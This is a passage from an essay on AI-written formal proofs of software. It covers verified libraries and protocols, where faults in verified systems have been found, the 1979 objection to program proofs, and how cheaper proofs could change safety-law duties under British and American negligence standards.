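The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, with all its libraries built in, running on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and link them differently. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to cover x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Covering x86 is considerably harder. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the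 RISC-V library and 316 in the x86 version.

Google DeepMind has used AI to prove more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's main software library, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote 6.5 million lines of proof without human help. For the result to hold, people have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's C code. The processor description could be reused for other programs.

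As proofs take less effort, specifications therefore become a larger share of the work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, and says it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsense proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Writing the specification still takes expertise. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from a company that sells verification, also say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

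### Proofs about code that AI wrote

AI also writes more of the code that needs checking. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives this as one reason for engineers' new interest in proof, because there may be nobody who understands a program written by an AI agent well enough to vouch for it.

Wei and colleagues had a language model write three robot controllers, including a safety governor that takes over from an underwater vehicle's operator when a collision is near. The 15 successful runs depended on feedback from the proof tools. The model produced no verified code in 30 single attempts without feedback, or in runs where it was told only whether its code compiled.

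These programs were short, at 220 to 618 lines of Java, and the team had to write the requirements itself, 23 for the simplest robot and 81 for the most complex. The software then translated the code into three mathematical models, so that the developer "never has to read the formal models". But an assessor would need some other reason to believe that the translation was right and that the formal properties meant the same as the English requirements.

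No certification authority or assessment body appears to have said publicly that it will accept proofs written by AI. For aircraft, the existing rules may already allow them. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool only if it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. If a qualified checker verifies every proof, the language model that wrote the proof should not need qualification. The developer would still have to justify the method, the assumptions and the specification under DO-333. An authority might be warier if AI had written the specification too, because a proof checker cannot determine whether the specification describes the intended behaviour.

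Proof is also only part of the cost of certification. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, divide the cost for car electronics into six parts: failure analysis, verification, tool qualification, tests with deliberately injected faults, audits, and recertification after updates. They have not tested this cost model against real projects and do not say how large each part is. If the six were equal, free verification would reduce the total by a sixth. They also consider it an unacceptable risk in certification that language models may invent things, and propose tying the models to a database of requirements and evidence.

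### Where faults in verified software have been

Researchers have found bugs in verified software. In 2017 a team led by Pedro Fonseca at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a result. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers, including CompCert, with millions of randomly generated programs.

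| Where the faults were | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code around the proved part | 11 | 6 |
| Specification, or the model of the processor | 3 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 2 | 0 |
| The proved part itself | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out a handful of cases in which CompCert crashed instead of producing a program.

The 11 bugs in the first row were mostly in code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. One system could lose data if the computer crashed while saving a snapshot. The proof covered the rules for agreeing on the data but not the code that wrote the file. The two faults in the verification tools matter because a faulty tool can report success for a proof that failed. Verification tools for neural networks have had similar faults.

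CompCert's first six faults were in a part that translated the C code before the proved stages began. The developers responded by extending the proof to cover more of that part. The other two faults arose because the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that the real processor could not represent, although the next tool caught it.

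The proved stages did very well in testing. Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler they tested, and reported more than 325 bugs in all. They found none in the version of CompCert then under development, after about six years of processor time. This is some of the best evidence that proof produces more reliable software, even though it comes from testing. But the study covered compilers, which have a precise specification because the C language has a written standard, and a car's perception system has no comparable specification.

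The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof can establish how a physical machine will behave, because a proof concerns a mathematical model of the machine. Engineers can narrow the gap by testing the model. The Anthropic project included an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. The roughly 850 differences were known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

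Leip is unusually explicit about the conditions under which a proof applies. The x86 theorem assumes one particular processor, requests for memory that always succeed, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. A drone maker would want to know this before starting a component "verified" in this sense during flight.

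A wrong specification is harder to detect than a missing assumption, because everything appears to work. The Boeing 737 MAX's software, for example, met its requirements. AI may make such errors more common, since it can produce theorems faster than people can read them. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers proved a different theorem from the one the paper claimed.

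Someone who wants to mislead an assessor can exploit the same gap. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small files for the proof checker Lean. Five of them seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another calls 1 a prime number. Stricter automatic checks expose three of these six tricks. The other three pass every automatic check because the file changes the meaning of a familiar term, which only a person who reads the definitions will notice. An assessor should therefore spend most of their time on definitions and assumptions, and very little on the proof.

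### The objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could never give people the confidence that mathematical proofs do. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem only after others have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. Many published proofs contain mistakes, and this social process finds the ones that matter.

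They said proofs about programs would get no such attention because they are long and dull, and nobody would want to read one or discuss it over coffee. The specifications would be nearly as complicated as the programs, so they too would contain errors. And because programs change constantly, a proof would be out of date before anyone had become familiar with it.

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of proving programs correct, called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Computer-checked proofs later provided a more useful reply. Nobody needs to read 200,000 lines of proof about seL4 if a small checker has verified each step. People can then concentrate on scrutinizing the specification and the checker, which thousands of people use for unrelated work. CompCert's test results suggest that this works. AI also weakens the objection about change, since a model can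 rewrite a proof when the program changes.

Their point about specifications has held up much better. Three of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications, even though experts had written them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, supports formal verification but has little confidence in a system just because it is called formally verified, since people mean many different things by the term. The social process also gave mathematicians understanding, which a checker doesn't provide. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines, and six checkers accept it, but Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works. The same lack of understanding could be a practical problem for a braking system, because engineers who don't know why a design is safe may not notice when a new tyre or a heavier battery breaks one of its assumptions.

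### Whether a cheaper proof becomes a duty

Safety law often requires precautions only up to a reasonable cost, so cheaper proof could change what the law demands without new legislation. In Britain, employers must reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety regulators describe the same test as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained it in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

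Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles, and a proof of their braking software would prevent an average of 0.2 deaths over the life of the fleet. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British officials use, the benefit is £400,000. A person-year of work costs £150,000. The law sets no fixed ratio for "grossly disproportionate", but the table uses three.

| | Proof written by hand | Proof written mostly by AI |
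|---|---|---|
| Work needed | 20 person-years | 4 person-years |
| Cost | £3 million | £600,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Reasonably practicable? | No | Yes |

In the second column, the company would have to pay for the proof even though it costs more than the expected benefit. The result depends heavily on the number of deaths prevented, which nobody can estimate well. If nine in ten dangerous faults are in the sensors or the requirements, the proof prevents only 0.02 deaths. The ratio then rises to 15, and even the cheap proof is not required.

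American negligence law weighs costs in a similar way, and courts can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a safety measure. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have kept them in port. Few tug companies supplied radios then, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the owners liable. Radios were cheap and reliable, and the judges refused to let the industry's habits set the standard. A lawyer could make the same argument about a cheap proof tool.

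The lawyer would also have to show that the tool would have prevented the accident. This might be easy for some coding errors, because an expert could run the tool on the crashed vehicle's software and show the counterexample. It would be much harder if the camera had failed to recognise a pedestrian, because the company could reply that no available proof covered the failure.

Regulators and courts also give weight to established good practice, and published standards are usually the best evidence of it. ISO 26262 only recommends formal verification, so a car company that followed the standard but chose other methods would have a reasonable defence for now. That defence would weaken if competitors began to use proof routinely, or if the next edition recommended it more strongly. Cheaper proofs make both more likely, and could also help claimants under European product liability law.

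A British court nearly had to decide what counts as a proof. In the 1980s, researchers at the Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and promoted it as having a proven design. Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell it, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the claim was false. Mathematicians had proved part of the chain from the specification to the circuit, but reviewers working for NASA found that the rest depended on simulation and informal checks. Charter went out of business before the case could be heard.
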